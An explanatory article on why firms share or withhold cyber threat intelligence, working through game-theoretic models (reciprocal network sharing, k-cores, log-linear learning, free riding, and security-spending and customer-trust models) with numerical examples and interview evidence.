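# Cyber threat information sharing between firms on a network, and payments that sustain it

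## What firms share about attacks, and why they hold back

Cyber threat information sharing is when organisations tell one another what they have learned about cyberattacks, so that an attack on one helps the others defend themselves. Some firms share through a membership body for their industry. Others email or telephone people they know at other firms.

Much of the difficulty is economic. A firm that reports an attack bears the burden of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to firms the attacker has not yet reached. Economists and computer scientists study this decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one line of this work, researchers model firms as points in a network, each deciding alone whether to share with the firms around it, and study how much an authority, such as a government or an industry association, would have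 to pay to make sharing worthwhile.

### Threat intelligence

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a standard introduction for practitioners. It defines threat information as anything related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker's activities. It reserves the term "threat intelligence" for information that somebody has already combined, analysed or put in context. Writers on the incentives to share generally use "threat intelligence" for both.

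Firms most commonly share indicators, which are technical traces suggesting that an attack is coming, under way or already over. Examples include the internet address of a command-and-control server (the machine from which an attacker directs infected computers), the hash of a malicious file (a short code, computed from the file's contents, that identifies it), and the subject line of a fraudulent email. Threat intelligence also includes recommended settings for security tools and descriptions of how a particular group of attackers works.

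Suppose an attacker emails staff across an industry with an attachment that installs malicious software. An employee at one manufacturer opens it, and the infected computer starts contacting a server for instructions. The manufacturer's security team notices the traffic, isolates the machine and records the server's address. The team then sends the address to a second firm, whose administrators add it to their firewall's block list. When somebody there opens the same attachment, the software cannot reach its server to receive instructions or send out stolen files. The second firm can also search its old network logs for the address to find machines that were infected before the warning came. Johnson and colleagues write that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase they borrow from Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security.

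Evidence from security vendors suggests that the mechanism works. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, tracked program files containing specially marked network indicators as they passed between vendors. Once an indicator spread, the threat was almost always disrupted. However, some vendors shared only some of what they extracted, which limited the value of the whole system. Because these vendors sell security, manufacturers and retailers may well behave differently.

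Threat intelligence also varies widely in value. *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2022) notes that news of an attack exploiting a previously unknown flaw is worth much more than another report of a familiar attack. Most of what firms exchange is of the less valuable kind. In *Share and benefit* (Reittinger, Grill and Pernul, 2026), security professionals said that they mainly share indicators, especially IP addresses, and that these typically go straight onto block lists.

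### Through a central body or directly

In a central arrangement, members send information to one body or post it in one forum, and every member can use it. The usual example is an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange threat intelligence. Johnson and colleagues describe an attacker flooding the websites of a group of companies with traffic. The companies organise their response on their ISAC's discussion portal, and the ISAC's law enforcement liaison works with the authorities to obtain court orders against the attacker's systems. A central body can also remove contributors' names and combine many small reports into a fuller picture. Joining such a body and reporting to it were voluntary in the United States when Naghizadeh and Liu reviewed the arrangements in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security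 Information Sharing* (2016).

Other firms share information with each other directly. In another of the NIST guide's scenarios, a company discovers that members of its accounting team have received fraudulent emails, and that all of them attended the same conference six months earlier. Its security staff contact the organisers and the other organisations that sent people. The group holds a conference call, compares the emails, and keeps in touch afterwards through an informal mailing list.

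Direct exchange appeals to firms that do not want to trust a middleman. Alexopoulos, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues (2019) observe in *TRIDEnT* that existing platforms rely on a trusted third party to run them, and that a firm will hesitate to give valuable data to a service a competitor controls. Some of the professionals Reittinger and colleagues interviewed worried about giving data to any central provider, even one that was not a competitor. They also saw no need for one, since the intelligence ends up in each firm's own security systems anyway.

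The two arrangements call for different models. When every report reaches every member, a researcher can model much of the arrangement using only the number of members. With direct exchange, a firm's gain depends on which firms share. A bank and a hospital that run the same email software can use each other's warnings, while a firm with different systems may have little use for either's. Researchers therefore draw a sharing network, a graph with a point for each firm and a link between any two firms that could use each other's threat intelligence, whether or not they have ever spoken. Collins and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, give similar technology as the reason for a link.

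Two linked firms are neighbours, and a firm's degree is its number of neighbours. Degree matters because preparing a report takes about the same work however many firms receive it. If the bank has five neighbours and the hospital has one, the bank can hope to receive intelligence from five firms for about the same work as the hospital.

### What sharing costs the sharer

The most obvious obstacle is the work involved. Someone has to document the attack, remove confidential details and convert the result into a format that other firms' tools can read. This takes software and trained staff, and Johnson and colleagues warn that the investment loses much of its value if partners turn out to use different formats. Small firms may also have little to share. One professional interviewed by Reittinger and colleagues estimated that 90% of incidents yield only "high-level insights".

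A report can also reach an attacker. Security logs and scan results reveal what a firm can detect, and an attacker who sees them can change methods or move to an easier target. An attacker can use even a bare list of addresses to work out which servers defenders have found, and then abandon those servers.

Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two share-price studies that found firms lost market value after announcing a breach, and they also mention the later loss of customers and business partners. But those studies measured public announcements. A confidential report to a few other firms does that much damage only if it leaks, or if someone identifies the sender and tells others. Anonymous reports reduce this risk but are less useful, because recipients trust them less and cannot tell whether two of them come from different victims.

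Legal risk also discourages sharing. Threat reports may contain personal data or material that a contract obliges the firm to protect, and careless disclosure can lead to a lawsuit. Company lawyers therefore limit what security staff may send, sometimes more tightly than the risk warrants. Some legislation aims to reduce this risk.

Finally, the recipient may be a rival. A successful attack on a competitor can drive its customers to a firm that withheld a warning, so a firm that shares may lose sales. Competitors can also free ride, benefiting from a firm's spending on detection while contributing nothing of their own. Alexopoulos and colleagues list free riding among the main reasons companies are reluctant to share.

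Nobody has a good measure of how these costs compare in money, but the interviews show how often people raised each concern. Of 15 professionals, most of them working in Europe, 14 mentioned distrust of the recipients and 13 doubted the benefit of sharing. Only four mentioned lack of time, and two mentioned the EU's data protection regulation. Labour, the cost that an outside authority could most easily estimate and repay, was therefore a much less common concern than distrust or doubt about the benefit. The categories overlap, though, as one of the doubters said that there was no incentive to take on the work.

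Models usually reduce all this to one or two numbers. In their 2022 paper, Collins and colleagues charge each sharing firm a fixed sum for the expense and labour of creating, packaging and sending intelligence, however many neighbours the firm has. A fixed sum is reasonable for staff time but suits the risk of leaks less well, since that risk presumably grows with each additional reader.

### The decision as a game

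The guide's last scenario describes a large retailer that loses millions of card numbers to criminals. It notifies its customers but doesn't release details of how the criminals did it, and within weeks the same methods succeed against several other retailers. Johnson and colleagues rightly present this as a failure to share. But the first retailer's theft had already happened, so publishing the details would have burdened it and spared only other firms the loss.

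Game theory can describe this situation as a game whose players are the firms. Each firm chooses to share or withhold, and each combination of choices gives every firm a payoff, a number that sums up how well it does. In the simplest example in Naghizadeh and Liu's paper, a firm gains a fixed amount whenever another firm shares and loses a fixed amount if it shares itself. The table below shows the game for two firms, with a gain of 5 and a loss of 2 (numbers chosen only for illustration). Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

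| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Firm A withholds | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Firm A decides unilaterally, meaning it chooses alone and takes B's choice as given. If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −2 by sharing and 0 by withholding. A firm's best response is the choice that gives it the most against a particular choice by the others. A's best response is to withhold in both cases, so withholding is a dominant choice, one that is best whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so withholding is dominant for B too.

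A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Both firms withholding is an equilibrium, because a firm that switched to sharing would fall from 0 to −2. If both share, either could move from 3 to 5 by withholding, so that is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium therefore leaves each firm with 0 when both could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the gain from the other firm's intelligence were 500 instead of 5, a firm would do better by 2 if it withheld, because it receives that intelligence whether or not it shares its own.

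The argument that withholding is dominant depends on a firm receiving the same intelligence whether or not it shares its own, which will not always be true. If firms send intelligence only to those that send some back, a firm that withholds avoids the burden of sharing but also loses the intelligence it would have received, so withholding is no longer dominant. Many games have no dominant choice. An equilibrium requires only that each firm's choice be best given what the others actually do, and a game may have several equilibria.

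The analysis can be useful even if firms never do these calculations. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, a survey of the field by Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), notes that sharing models are usually meant for an authority, which could use one to predict, before adopting a policy, how firms would respond. The authority would need to know the payoffs, but the survey criticizes existing models for treating threat intelligence as an abstract quantity without units and for using no real data on what a report is worth or what a breach costs. The same objection applies to the 5 and the 2 in the table.

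### From two firms to networks

Of the 80 papers the same survey covers, 12 deal with sharing, and the earliest of these model two firms deciding whether, when and how much to share. Older studies of two firms had results that depended heavily on what the researchers assumed about spending. Naghizadeh and Liu summarise two examples. In a 2003 model by Gordon and colleagues, a partner's information replaces some of a firm's own security spending, and firms do not share unless somebody adds an incentive. In 2005, Gal-Or and Ghose assumed that sharing could also win customers' confidence, and found that if this effect is strong enough, one firm's sharing encourages the other to share more.

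Models of many firms with a trusted third party came next. In one of them, each firm chooses how much to spend on finding weaknesses in its own network and how much of what it finds to send to the third party, which combines the reports and returns the result to every firm. The more a firm sends, the more its reputation suffers. The last group is distributed models, which have no third party and in which firms decide unilaterally whether to share with their neighbours in a network. The survey places only one study in this group, Collins, Xu and Brown (2021), *Paying Firms to Share Cyber Threat Intelligence*, which the survey's own three authors wrote.

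That count of one is somewhat unreliable, because the survey covers only the top results of a handful of Google Scholar searches and excludes venues with low citation scores. Its grouping is also slightly inconsistent. It first places models in which firms form coalitions among those with a trusted third party, but later treats them as models of distributed firms.

*Shall we collaborate?* (Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana, 2016) is an earlier model of sharing on a network. It simulates organisations that depend on one another's services, so an attack on one damages those that rely on it. After each attack, the victim decides which others to warn, and warning a trusted partner costs less than warning a stranger. Each organisation follows one fixed rule for the whole run, such as sharing only with those on which it directly depends. The simulation can therefore show which rules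 limit the damage, but not whether a firm would gain by abandoning its own rule while the others kept theirs. *Paying Firms* applies this second test, which determines whether the firms' choices form an equilibrium.

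## A network of firms that share only with those who share back

In the two-firm game above, Firm A receives Firm B's intelligence whether or not it sends any of its own. Collins and colleagues' 2022 model of a sharing network instead assumes that sharing is reciprocal, so intelligence passes between two neighbours only if both choose to share. They reason that threat intelligence is so sensitive that firms will demand some in return before sharing theirs.

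Reciprocity changes the incentives even with only two firms. With the same gain of 5 and loss of 2, each firm still gets 3 if both share, and a firm that shares alone gets −2. But a firm that withholds now gets 0 whatever the other does, so each firm does best by matching the other's choice. The game has two equilibria, one in which both firms share and one in which neither does, and the firms' problem is reaching the first, which is better for both.

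### The payoff formula

On a network, firm i's payoff is

Uᵢ = aᵢ × (−cᵢ + Σ aⱼvⱼ)

where the sum Σ runs over firm i's neighbours. The firm's own choice is aᵢ, which equals 1 if it shares and 0 if it withholds. Sharing costs it a fixed sum, cᵢ. Each neighbour j makes its own choice aⱼ, and vⱼ is what j's intelligence is worth to a firm that receives it. A neighbour that shares therefore adds vⱼ to the sum, and a neighbour that withholds adds nothing. Multiplying the whole bracket by aᵢ builds in reciprocity, because a firm with aᵢ = 0 gets 0 however much its neighbours share.

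If nobody else shares, a firm gets −cᵢ by sharing and 0 by withholding. No sharing is therefore an equilibrium on any network whenever costs are positive, however valuable the intelligence. Full sharing is also an equilibrium if the intelligence each firm receives from its neighbours is worth at least what sharing costs that firm. When every firm's intelligence has the same value v, full sharing is a strict equilibrium if v is greater than each firm's cost cᵢ divided by its number of neighbours, because any firm that alone stopped sharing would be worse off. Firms with fewer neighbours therefore need more valuable intelligence from each one. If sharing costs them the same, a hospital with one neighbour needs intelligence five times as valuable as a bank with five neighbours does.

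### The largest group that can keep sharing

Often only some firms can sustain sharing. Suppose every firm has the same cost c of sharing and gains the same value v from each neighbour that shares. A firm with m sharing neighbours gains mv, so sharing is worthwhile only if m is at least c/v. We can find the largest equilibrium by starting with every firm sharing and removing each firm that has fewer than c/v neighbours. This may leave other firms with too few neighbours, so we recount among the remaining firms and repeat until no more need to be removed.

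The procedure works because a firm removed in the first round would lose by sharing even if all its neighbours shared, so it cannot share in any equilibrium. Firms removed in the second round cannot share either, because they could cover their costs only if firms already ruled out shared. Every firm left at the end has enough sharing neighbours to cover its costs. Mathematicians call this group the k-core, the largest group in which every member has at least k links to other members. Here k is c/v, rounded up to a whole number.

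In a network of six firms, A, B, C, D and E are all linked to one another, and F is linked only to A. If v = 1 and c = 1.5, a firm gains from sharing only when at least two of its neighbours share. F has one neighbour and would get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by sharing, so it withholds. Each of the other five still has four sharing neighbours and gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. In the largest equilibrium, therefore, those five share and F withholds. The only other equilibrium is no sharing, because if three or four of the five shared, the others among the five would gain by sharing too.

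The network as a whole is worse off without F, because F's intelligence would be worth 1 to A, while sharing would leave F only 0.5 worse off. A payment could cover F's loss, and Collins and colleagues had already studied such payments in *Paying Firms to Share Cyber Threat Intelligence*.

A firm's degree alone does not determine whether it can share. If a firm has ten neighbours with no other links, then at the same cost and value all ten drop out in the first round, leaving the firm with nobody to share with. Three firms linked in a triangle can sustain sharing, though each has only two neighbours. Degree matters more when firms know only their own degree. *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (2014) describes such a game with the same payoff formula. In every equilibrium, players with a degree above some cutoff take part and those below it stay out.

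The k-core also shows how fragile an arrangement is. With v = 1 and c = 1.5 as before, ten firms in a ring, each linked to the firm on either side, can all share at a profit of 0.5 each. If one firm's cost rises above 2, it stops sharing. Its two neighbours then have only one sharing partner each, so they stop too, and so on around the ring until nobody shares. In the group of five, the loss of one firm leaves the others with three sharing neighbours each, and they continue. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) shows that in games of this type, the effect of a small change either stops or spreads without weakening, so it may affect nobody or nearly everybody.

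Langtry and colleagues also extend the k-core argument to players with different thresholds. For the sharing model, this means that each round removes any firm whose remaining neighbours supply less than its own cost.

The paper gives two reasons to expect the largest equilibrium. It leaves every player at least as well off as any other equilibrium does, and it is the outcome when players choose one after another and each looks ahead. The theorem requires that every player benefit when neighbours take part, but under reciprocity a firm that withholds does not benefit from its neighbours' sharing. The reasoning still works for the six firms. If A shares first and B follows, both can foresee that C will join, because C will then have two sharing neighbours.

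If firms consider only what others are doing now, the prediction reverses. Starting from no sharing, each firm would lose 1.5 by sharing first, so none does. Langtry and colleagues describe this as the outcome when coordination failures are as severe as possible. No sharing is also the more natural starting point for firms that have never exchanged anything.

### A score for the whole network

Collins and colleagues use a potential function to study how firms move between equilibria. The potential is a single number for the whole network. When one firm alone changes its choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that firm's payoff. In the sharing model, with a common value v, the potential is the sum of the costs of all firms that withhold, plus v for every link between two sharing firms. When a firm starts to share, the potential falls by that firm's cost and rises by v for each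 neighbour that shares, which matches the change in the firm's payoff.

For the six firms, with F withholding, the potential is as follows.

| Firms sharing among A to E | Potential |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 11.5 |

The potential peaks at both equilibria and dips between them, when two firms share. It is higher at the equilibrium where five firms share. If F also shared, the potential would fall to 11, because F would lose 0.5.

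An active link benefits the firms at both ends, but the potential counts its value only once, so the potential does not measure the firms' total payoff. The total payoff is 12.5 when five firms share and 13 when all six do, so the outcome with the highest potential is not the one with the highest total payoff.

### Firms that always choose their best response

In best-response dynamics, one randomly picked firm at a time reconsiders its choice and takes the option with the higher payoff, given what its neighbours are doing now. In the six-firm example, each change raises the potential, so the firms can never return to an earlier combination of choices and must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

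Which outcome the firms reach depends on how many are sharing at the start. If three of the five are sharing, the other two gain by joining, so all five end up sharing. If only one is sharing, it has no partner and stops. If two are sharing, the outcome depends on which firm reconsiders first. If one of the three withholding firms does, it joins and the rest follow. If one of the two sharing firms does, it stops and sharing collapses. Starting from two, the chance that all five end up sharing is therefore 3 in 5.

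Collins and colleagues prove a weaker general result. If full sharing is a strict equilibrium, and every combination of choices has some chance of being the starting point, then the probability of full sharing is above zero at every later time. This guarantees very little, because the proof relies on the chance that all the firms start out sharing. Without F, if each of the other five firms makes its first choice by coin toss, the proof guarantees a 1 in 32 chance of full sharing, although the true chance of ending there is about 69%. If the firms begin with nobody sharing, the starting condition is not met and the chance is zero.

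### Firms that sometimes make mistakes

Under log-linear learning, firms can escape a bad equilibrium because they sometimes make mistakes. As before, one firm at a time reconsiders its choice, but now it is more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option. If sharing would bring it a payoff of x, it shares with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)). The temperature τ sets how often firms make mistakes. At high temperatures a firm chooses almost at random, and as τ approaches zero it almost always takes its best response.

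Suppose none of the six is sharing, so x is −1.5. At a temperature of 0.5, a firm shares by mistake about 5% of the time it reconsiders. At 0.1, it does so about three times in ten million.

Because mistakes never stop, the network never settles for good, but it spends much more time in some states than in others. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, give the standard formula, in which the long-run probability of a state is proportional to e raised to the power of its potential divided by the temperature τ. At a temperature of 0.5, the state with five firms sharing is about 150 times as likely as no sharing. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the state with the highest potential approaches 1, and game theorists call that state stochastically stable.

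Collins and colleagues prove that full sharing is stochastically stable if v is greater than 2cᵢ divided by degree for every firm, which is twice the threshold for full sharing to be a strict equilibrium. The doubling can be understood through a firm that thinks each neighbour is as likely to share as to withhold. It expects half the benefit of full sharing, so it shares only if that half exceeds its cost. For A to E without F, full sharing is an equilibrium once v exceeds 0.375, and mistakes lead the firms to it in the long run once v exceeds 0.75.

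The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For F it requires v above 3, but at v = 2 full sharing by all six firms already has the highest potential, at 22, compared with 21.5 when F withholds and 9 when no firm shares. The proof assigns each firm only half of a link's value because the firms at both ends might withhold. But if F withholds while A shares, F's choice alone loses the link's full value.

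### How long the long run is

Rarer mistakes make the selection sharper but slower. To leave the no-sharing state, one of the firms A to E must share at a loss of 1.5, and a second must join at a loss of 0.5 before the first gives up. A third firm gains by joining only once those two are sharing. At a temperature of 0.1, leaving the state takes hundreds of millions of steps on average, where a step is one firm reconsidering once. No group of security teams will revise its policy that many times.

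Glenn Ellison argued in 1993 that a long-run prediction matters only if firms can reach the predicted outcome in reasonable time. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, show that the time needed depends heavily on the shape of the network. Suppose many firms have four neighbours each, with v = 1 and c = 1.5, so that full sharing is stochastically stable. If the firms sit in a ring and each is linked to the nearest two on either side, two adjacent firms that share by mistake can lead the next firm, which is linked to both, to share as well. Sharing then spreads around the ring without further mistakes. If the links are random, two sharing firms seldom have a neighbour in common, so a small cluster cannot grow. Montanari and Saberi's results imply that the wait for full sharing can then increase exponentially with the number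 of firms.

They also class densely connected networks as slow, but that finding applies less directly to the sharing model. Players in their games respond to the fraction of neighbours that have switched. In the sharing model the cost is fixed, so a firm needs a fixed number of partners, and enlarging a fully linked group does not make the initial mistakes more costly. Dense networks would be slow here too if the cost grew with a firm's number of links, as the risk of leaks may.

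The learning rule also assumes that a firm withholding intelligence can work out what it would receive if it shared, although it has never seen its neighbours' intelligence. One professional whom Reittinger and colleagues interviewed said that he could not assess the effect of sharing on his own organisation.

### Intelligence whose value changes

So far v has been constant. The main aim of the 2022 paper was to let it vary, because some reports are worth far more than others and because value may depend on what firms did before. For example, firms may get better at using one another's reports with practice, and attackers may respond to sharing by switching to methods that are harder to detect.

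Collins and colleagues let the value of each firm's intelligence vary in any way, provided it never falls below some minimum. They compare the real game with a benchmark in which the value always equals that minimum. Both games start from the same point, and the same firm reconsiders at each step. The payoff from sharing is always at least as high in the real game, and each extra firm that shares raises that payoff for its neighbours. Collins and colleagues show how to link the random choices in the two games so that any firm sharing in the benchmark also shares in the real game. Full sharing is therefore at least as likely in the real game as in the benchmark at every moment. Both conditions carry over, with the minimum in place of v.

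This elegantly avoids modelling the fluctuations, but it requires a minimum that holds for every firm at every time. If one firm occasionally sends a worthless report, the minimum for the whole network is zero, and both conditions fail at any positive cost, even if the average report is very valuable. The paper leaves to future work the case where the comparison with the benchmark holds only on average.

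A simulation of ten firms in a ring illustrates the result, with a cost of 0.4 for each firm and a temperature of 0.1. The value of intelligence varies at random between 0.401 and 0.501, while in the benchmark it stays at 0.401. Each firm has two neighbours, so the long-run condition requires a value above 0.4, which the benchmark only just meets. Over 25 trials, the firms with varying values quickly reached full sharing and were often in that state, while the benchmark firms spent much less time in it.

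The long-run formula accounts for the difference. With the value fixed at 0.401, it predicts that all ten firms share about 28% of the time and that none share about 25% of the time. With the value fixed at 0.451, the average in the varying game, it predicts that all ten share about 85% of the time. A modest rise in value near the threshold therefore has a large effect. The simulation draws its values at random, so it does not test the more interesting cases in which the value depends on what the firms did earlier.

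### Reciprocity and the single choice

The interviews give reciprocity some support. Three of the professionals said that within closed groups their firms shared intelligence they had collected themselves, and that receiving little in return often slowed the exchange. But interviewees also wanted senders to be anonymous to other members of the group. A firm that cannot identify senders cannot refuse to deal with neighbours that send nothing, so someone else would have to enforce reciprocity. Otherwise, a firm could take intelligence and give none, which would make withholding attractive again.

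In the model, each firm also makes one choice that covers all its neighbours and everything it knows. Real firms can be more selective, like some of the security vendors that Galloway and colleagues tracked. The interviewed professionals also wanted to decide which community received their reports.

Limiting each firm to a single choice is harmless when the cost of sharing is a fixed sum, because a firm that has already paid to prepare a report gains from every extra partner. The limit matters when the cost depends on who receives the report. Suppose A expects to lose 4 if E, a competitor, learns about its defences. If A to E all share, A now gets 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so in the model A withholds from everyone. In practice, A could exchange reports with only B, C and D and make 1.5.

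## When a firm can take intelligence without giving any

Sharing is reciprocal only if a firm that sends nothing also receives nothing. A mailing list that sends every warning to every subscriber doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a portal that all members can read. A firm in such a group knows it will get the others' intelligence whether or not it contributes.

### The prisoner's dilemma with many firms

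Naghizadeh and Liu model this with N identical firms, each of which decides once whether to share what it knows. In the simplest version, a firm gains G from every other firm that shares and loses L if it shares. If z other firms share, it gets zG − L by sharing and zG by withholding. Withholding is better by L for any z, so it is the dominant strategy. In the only equilibrium, no firm shares and every firm gets 0.

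If all N firms shared, each would get (N − 1)G − L, which is positive when G > L/(N − 1). With L = 2, two firms are better off both sharing than both withholding only if each gains more than 2 from the other's intelligence. In a group of 21, a gain above 0.1 from each other member is enough. Larger groups therefore have more to gain from sharing, but a firm's own reason to withhold is just as strong in a group of 21 as in a pair. *A Systems Dynamics Approach to Understand Threat Intelligence Sharing* (Zeijlemaker, Pal and Siegel, 2026) describes sharing as a public good, the economists' term for a benefit that people can enjoy without helping to provide it.

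A second version allows for overlap, since several firms may report the same attack. Each extra sharer then adds less than the one before, and full sharing can be more than the group needs. Suppose there are ten firms, L is 2, and each firm's gain is the square root of the number of others that share. Full sharing gives each firm 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 0 if no firm shares. But the tenth firm loses 2 by sharing and adds only about 1.5 to the combined gains of the other nine. The total payoff is highest when six firms share, so an authority that paid all ten would partly be paying for duplicate reports.

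In Naghizadeh and Liu's model, a firm that shares also gains some trust from customers and partners. Withholding is the dominant strategy only because they assume this trust is worth less than the cost of sharing. A firm that valued the trust above that cost would share without any further incentive.

### The six firms without reciprocity

On a network, a firm gains only from its neighbours. Without reciprocity, the payoff formula becomes

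Uᵢ = −aᵢcᵢ + Σ aⱼvⱼ

The firm's own choice aᵢ now multiplies only its cost, and the firm receives its neighbours' intelligence whether or not it shares. The table applies this to the earlier network, in which A to E are all linked to one another and F is linked only to A. As before, each neighbour's intelligence is worth 1 and sharing costs 1.5, so L = 1.5.

| Firm | Payoff if all six share | Payoff if it alone withholds, with reciprocity | Payoff if it alone withholds, without reciprocity |
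|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 0 | 5 |
| B, C, D or E | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| F | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With reciprocity, A to E would each lose by withholding. Without it, every firm gains exactly 1.5 by withholding, although A has five neighbours and F has one. Degree affects how much intelligence a firm receives, but the firm receives the same amount whether or not it shares. An authority must therefore offer each firm more than L, which is 1.5, or just over 9 for all six. With reciprocity, paying F just over 0.5 would have made full sharing an equilibrium. The larger payments make it the only equilibrium, because a firm that receives more than 1.5 for sharing will share whatever the others do.

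The firms' total payoff is highest when F free rides, however, so paying all six to share is not the best use of the money. With reciprocity, F's decision to share raised the total because A and F both began to receive intelligence. Here F already has A's intelligence, and F's report is worth 1 to A but costs F 1.5. The total is therefore 13.5 when A to E share and 13 when F joins them.

Random mistakes will rarely get all six firms sharing either. Under log-linear learning at a temperature of 0.5, each firm still shares by mistake about 5% of the time, but one firm's mistake no longer gives another a reason to share. All six would therefore share at once less than one ten-millionth of the time.

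### Telling the two problems apart

With reciprocity, firms face a coordination problem, in which each would share if enough others did. Without it, they face a free-riding problem, in which no firm would share however many others did. Both models have an equilibrium with little sharing, so low sharing in practice is consistent with either. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

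An observer could start by checking whether a member that stops contributing still receives warnings months later, which would show that free riding is possible. If the other members cut it off, they are enforcing reciprocity.

Watching a firm that stops sharing for an outside reason, perhaps because a new owner's lawyers forbid it, would also help. In a coordination problem, neighbours that found sharing barely worthwhile will stop too, because they have lost a partner. If the problem is free riding, they have no such reason to change. The outside cause matters because firms that start and stop together may be responding to the same wave of attacks.

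A temporary payment would be a more expensive test but a more useful one for policy. An authority could pay every firm to share for a year and then stop paying. If the problem was coordination, sharing can continue, because each firm now has partners it would lose by withholding. If it was free riding, sharing will end when the payments do. The test isn't conclusive, because firms that bought software and trained staff during the year may find sharing cheaper afterwards and continue even if the problem was free riding.

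Real groups may have both problems at once, for example when members want both a fair return and the anonymity that Reittinger and colleagues' interviewees asked for. In some groups, a few members may also contribute year after year while the rest only read. Neither simple model explains that pattern when all firms have the same costs. The regular contributors must gain something from sharing that the others don't. Models that include security budgets, customers and competitors suggest possible gains.

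### When intelligence replaces a firm's own spending

Naghizadeh and Liu hold each firm's security spending fixed, whereas Gordon and colleagues let two firms choose theirs. Gordon and colleagues found that a firm can have a reason to withhold information even when reports take no staff time and never leak. They also leave out rivalry, so a breach at one firm neither helps nor harms the other. A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more on security. Its partner's spending also lowers that chance, in proportion to how much of its security information the partner shares. Each firm first announces the proportion it will share, and then both set their budgets.

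In the simplest version, a dollar of the partner's shared spending protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own. Suppose each firm would spend $10 alone, and each shares half of what it spends. Each then spends $6.67 and receives the equivalent of $3.33 from the other, so it gets $10 of protection for two-thirds of the price.

If the first firm shares nothing while the second still shares half, the second gets no help and goes back to spending 10. Half of that reaches the first firm, which needs to add only 5. By withholding, the first firm cuts its spending from 6.67 to 5 and stays just as safe. The second firm can make the same calculation, and if both withhold, they are back to spending 10 each.

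Gordon and colleagues prove that a firm's costs rise with the proportion it shares, although the proposition as printed has the wrong sign. They conclude that the only equilibrium is for neither firm to share, which is slightly too strong. If one firm withholds, the other loses nothing by sharing, because reporting costs it nothing, so one-sided sharing is also an equilibrium. Any cost of reporting, however small, would eliminate that equilibrium.

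The result depends on the assumption that receiving intelligence reduces the benefit of a firm's own spending. A firm withholds intelligence so that its partner keeps spending. If intelligence instead made spending more productive, the partner would spend more after receiving it. Gordon and colleagues mention this case in a footnote and call it unrealistic. They are probably right about lists of malicious addresses, since a firm that receives a good list has less need to compile one. A description of an attacker's methods may be different, because it is of little use to a firm without the staff to search for those methods.

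Even if an authority could enforce sharing, it might not reduce breaches. Enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost in this model, but firms may respond by spending less on security. In one numerical example, a firm that begins to receive intelligence cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%.

### When sharing brings in customers

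Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by adding customers to the model. Two firms with competing products first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then set their prices.

A firm that shares loses customers if the information leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose give the example of Next Generation Software Services, which cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems. The company claimed in January 2003 that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties. The firm that receives the information gains customers, because they trust its security more when a competitor is helping it.

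A firm that shares takes on risk while its rival gains customers, but sharing can still be profitable because of its effect on prices. A rival with stronger demand charges more, which lets the sharer charge more too. This benefit is greater when customers switch more readily between the two products, so in this model closer competitors share more, and two firms with no customers in common would share nothing. Sharing and security spending are also complements: when one firm increases either, the other responds by increasing both, as long as a firm's security spending doesn't take too many customers from its rival.

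All of this depends on customers' extra confidence, without which neither firm shares. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that the first small amount of sharing brings in more than it loses through leaks, and that the last small amount loses more than it brings in. Their finding that firms share some information but never all of it follows almost directly from those two assumptions.

The mechanism is most believable for security vendors, whose corporate customers may well know about such alliances and buy the products that shared intelligence improves. It is less believable for supermarkets, since shoppers are unlikely to choose one because a competitor sends it lists of malicious addresses. Yet competition seems to hinder sharing even among vendors. Daniel (2025), who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security vendors exchange intelligence, writes in *How Threat Sharing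 Hones Your Competitive Edge* that the industry has struggled to find lasting ways of sharing, "especially in the face of competitive pressures".

### Competitors with the same flaws

*Strategic Discovery and Sharing of Vulnerabilities in Competitive Environments* (Khouzani, Pham and Cid, 2014) studies competing firms that rely on the same software, so a flaw in it exposes them all. Each firm decides how much to spend on looking for flaws and then how many of its discoveries to share.

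*A Model for Secure and Mutually Beneficial Software Vulnerability Sharing* (Davidson, Fenn and Cid, 2016) extends the work to two firms that flaws affect differently. A firm that finds a flaw can fix its own product and tell nobody. If the rival's product stays vulnerable, the finder gains an advantage worth δ, while the rival suffers a competitive loss that may be larger or smaller than δ. But an insecure product also damages confidence in the whole sector, which costs both firms τ. The rival also bears direct losses, such as compensation to its customers.

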